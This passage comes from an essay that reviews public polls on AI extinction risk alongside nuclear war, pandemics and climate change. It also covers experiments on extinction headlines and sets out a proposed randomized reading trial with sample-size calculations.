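Many of them mentioned climate change, which the sentence leaves out. Younger people were especially likely to say that other priorities mattered more (43%, compared with 28% of older people). In the United States, though, adding climate change to the comparison would probably make it less convincing to Republicans. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 American adults, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction. The figures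 were 35% and 19% for pandemics, and 56% and 55% for nuclear war. Nuclear war is therefore probably the safest comparison for an author who wants to reach readers from both parties.

The "not yet" answers are from 2023 and are more outdated than the rest. One person dismissed the risk because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take down text messages reliably. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". The attack on Hugging Face would probably make the first person reconsider, but not necessarily the second.

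### Where does the public rank AI?

People who see AI risk listed with nuclear war and pandemics usually rank it well below them, which is some evidence that the listing doesn't make AI risk more credible.

| Survey | What people were judging | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, published 2019 | Harm would be severe or catastrophic | 35% | 69% | 43% | 53% |
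| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | 42% | Second place | 8% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Three likeliest causes of extinction, unprompted | 9% | 42% | 58% | 37% |
| YouGov, US, 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | 16% | 55% | 34% | 26% |

The earliest figures come from *Topline questionnaire*, part of a survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Each person judged five of 15 global risks. The nuclear war figure covers all weapons of mass destruction, and the climate change figure is for governments and businesses failing to deal with it. AI had the lowest share of "severe" or "catastrophic" answers of all 15, just below synthetic biology (37%). About 15% of people had no opinion on AI's impact, but AI still comes last without them. The question was about widespread harm to people, the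 economy and the environment, not extinction.

The other three surveys did ask about extinction, but the format changed the results considerably. In Britain, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 people to name causes of extinction without giving them a list, and 9% named AI. YouGov gave British people a list in 2023, and 17% chose AI. For climate change, 58% named it unprompted but 38% chose it from the list, partly because people given the list chose fewer causes.

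Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for AI's higher share on the list. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may have thought of it but worried about looking silly, and seeing it on a list reassured them that it was a respectable answer. The second explanation is how a comparison might lend credibility. However, the two polls also differed in their samples and dates, and appearing on a list isn't enough to make a danger believable, since 3% chose the zombie apocalypse on YouGov's 2025 list.

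Another British result suggests that fear of one catastrophe doesn't spread easily to others. YouGov found that 43% of people thought nuclear war was among the most likely causes of human extinction in January 2022. The figure rose to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the figures for other causes stayed about the same. If reading works like news, a frightening chapter on nuclear war would make people more worried about nuclear war but not much more worried about AI.

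People can want action even on a risk they rank low. In 2022 only 16% of Britons thought the death of all the bees was among the most likely causes of extinction, but YouGov found that 72% wanted the government to prepare for it. The same may be true of AI, so campaigners might be able to win support for safety rules without convincing anyone that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

### The polls of 2026

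By autumn 2026, most Americans said they were worried about AI when pollsters asked about it by itself. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), a poll for Politico had found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Both polls came soon after several Anthropic employees publicly warned about extinction, so some of the concern may fade.

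These figures don't show that AI has overtaken other catastrophes, because nobody had to choose between them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 voters in May and June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who expected extinction therefore ranked other issues higher. Perhaps they thought extinction was far off or that voting couldn't prevent it, or perhaps "likely" was an easy answer to give. Believing in the risk is clearly different from giving it priority, and comparing AI with other catastrophes might affect one without the other.

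The only 2026 ranking that put AI near the top was about its harm to politics and the economy rather than global catastrophe. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, AI harming the political process came third, just behind world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked well above climate change. A Bengali report on the survey in the Bangladeshi magazine Kishor Alo (2026) gives the shares as 51.9% and 49.7%, compared with 48.2% for biological warfare. It also says the survey included questions on AI for the first time this year, so AI's appearance in the top ten doesn't show that fear of it has risen.

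People also seem to fear misuse more than takeover. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. This suggests that an introduction might be more convincing if it linked AI to pandemics, by describing someone using AI to make a virus, than if it listed them as competing risks.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

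A comparison that persuades people could still make them care less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this with their headlines. In each of the three experiments, people saw five headlines with short introductions, all on the same theme, while a control group saw nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

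The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

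The one hint of distraction disappeared in a larger test, which is fairly good evidence against a big effect from a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about books, which take hours to read and make a sustained case for what matters most. The headlines were also only about AI, so the experiments can't show whether reading about AI makes people care less about nuclear war, or the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi did ask how important people found other societal issues, but they don't discuss the answers in their article.

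### A trial that could answer the question

A proper test would randomly assign people to read one of three texts:

- an introduction to several risks, including AI;
- an introduction to AI risk alone;
- a neutral text of the same length on an unrelated subject.

The first two texts should have identical pages on AI. Otherwise, if the general introduction did worse, nobody could tell whether the comparison had hurt it or whether it said less about AI. The AI-only text would then be shorter, so the researchers could add unrelated chapters to match the lengths.

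Researchers should recruit sceptics using estimates collected several weeks beforehand, for instance people who gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction or collapse by 2100. They should ask for these estimates among questions on other subjects, so that people don't guess the purpose. Some people who give a very low number once will give a higher one the next time without having read anything. The group that reads the neutral text shows how large this effect is.

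A sceptic's estimate could rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and hardly change an average of percentages. The researchers would do better to ask for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and compare ratios. They should also ask how worried people are about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, to see whether worry about one reduces worry about the others, and repeat all the questions after one month and after six months.

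The number of people depends on the size of the effect, *d*, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary). For each group the formula is:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *d* = 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect, *n* is 15.68 / 0.04, or 392 people per group. This is a reasonable target because Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had an effect of roughly *d* = 0.2, if answers to their five-point question had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Field's experiment on AI experts had about 22 people per text, so it could reliably have detected only effects of about *d* = 0.84 or larger.

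| Effect (*d*) | People per group | Three groups | Three groups if 35% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 | About 290 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 | About 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 4,704 | About 7,200 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 18,816 | About 29,000 |

The 35% dropout rate comes from Alexander's experiment on his readers. The trial would be affordable with 1,800 people. Rethink Priorities paid people about £9 an hour in June 2023, so three hours of reading each would cost nearly £50,000, plus the cost of finding the sceptics and surveying them again.

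But 392 people per group would only be enough to test whether either introduction persuades sceptics more than the neutral text does. The difference between the two introductions is likely to be smaller. If the AI-only text moved sceptics by 0.2 and the comparison with other catastrophes added another 0.1, the researchers would need 1,568 people per group to detect the addition. If it added 0.05, they would need 6,272, and paying that many sceptics to read for three hours would probably be too expensive.

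Researchers could first run a cheaper experiment, showing half of a sample the CAIS sentence and the other half a version without pandemics and nuclear war. To detect a drop in agreement from 59% to 54%, they would need about 1,540 people for each version, but each person would need only a minute or two. Other versions could mention climate change or asteroids. The results would show whether the comparison attracts more people than it puts off, though not how a whole book affects its readers.

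We wouldn't learn much about superforecasters from either experiment, because there are too few of them to fill the groups. There are enough AI researchers in principle, but only about 15% of those AI Impacts invited answered its 2023 survey, and an experiment that also asked them to read a book would probably get a lower response rate.
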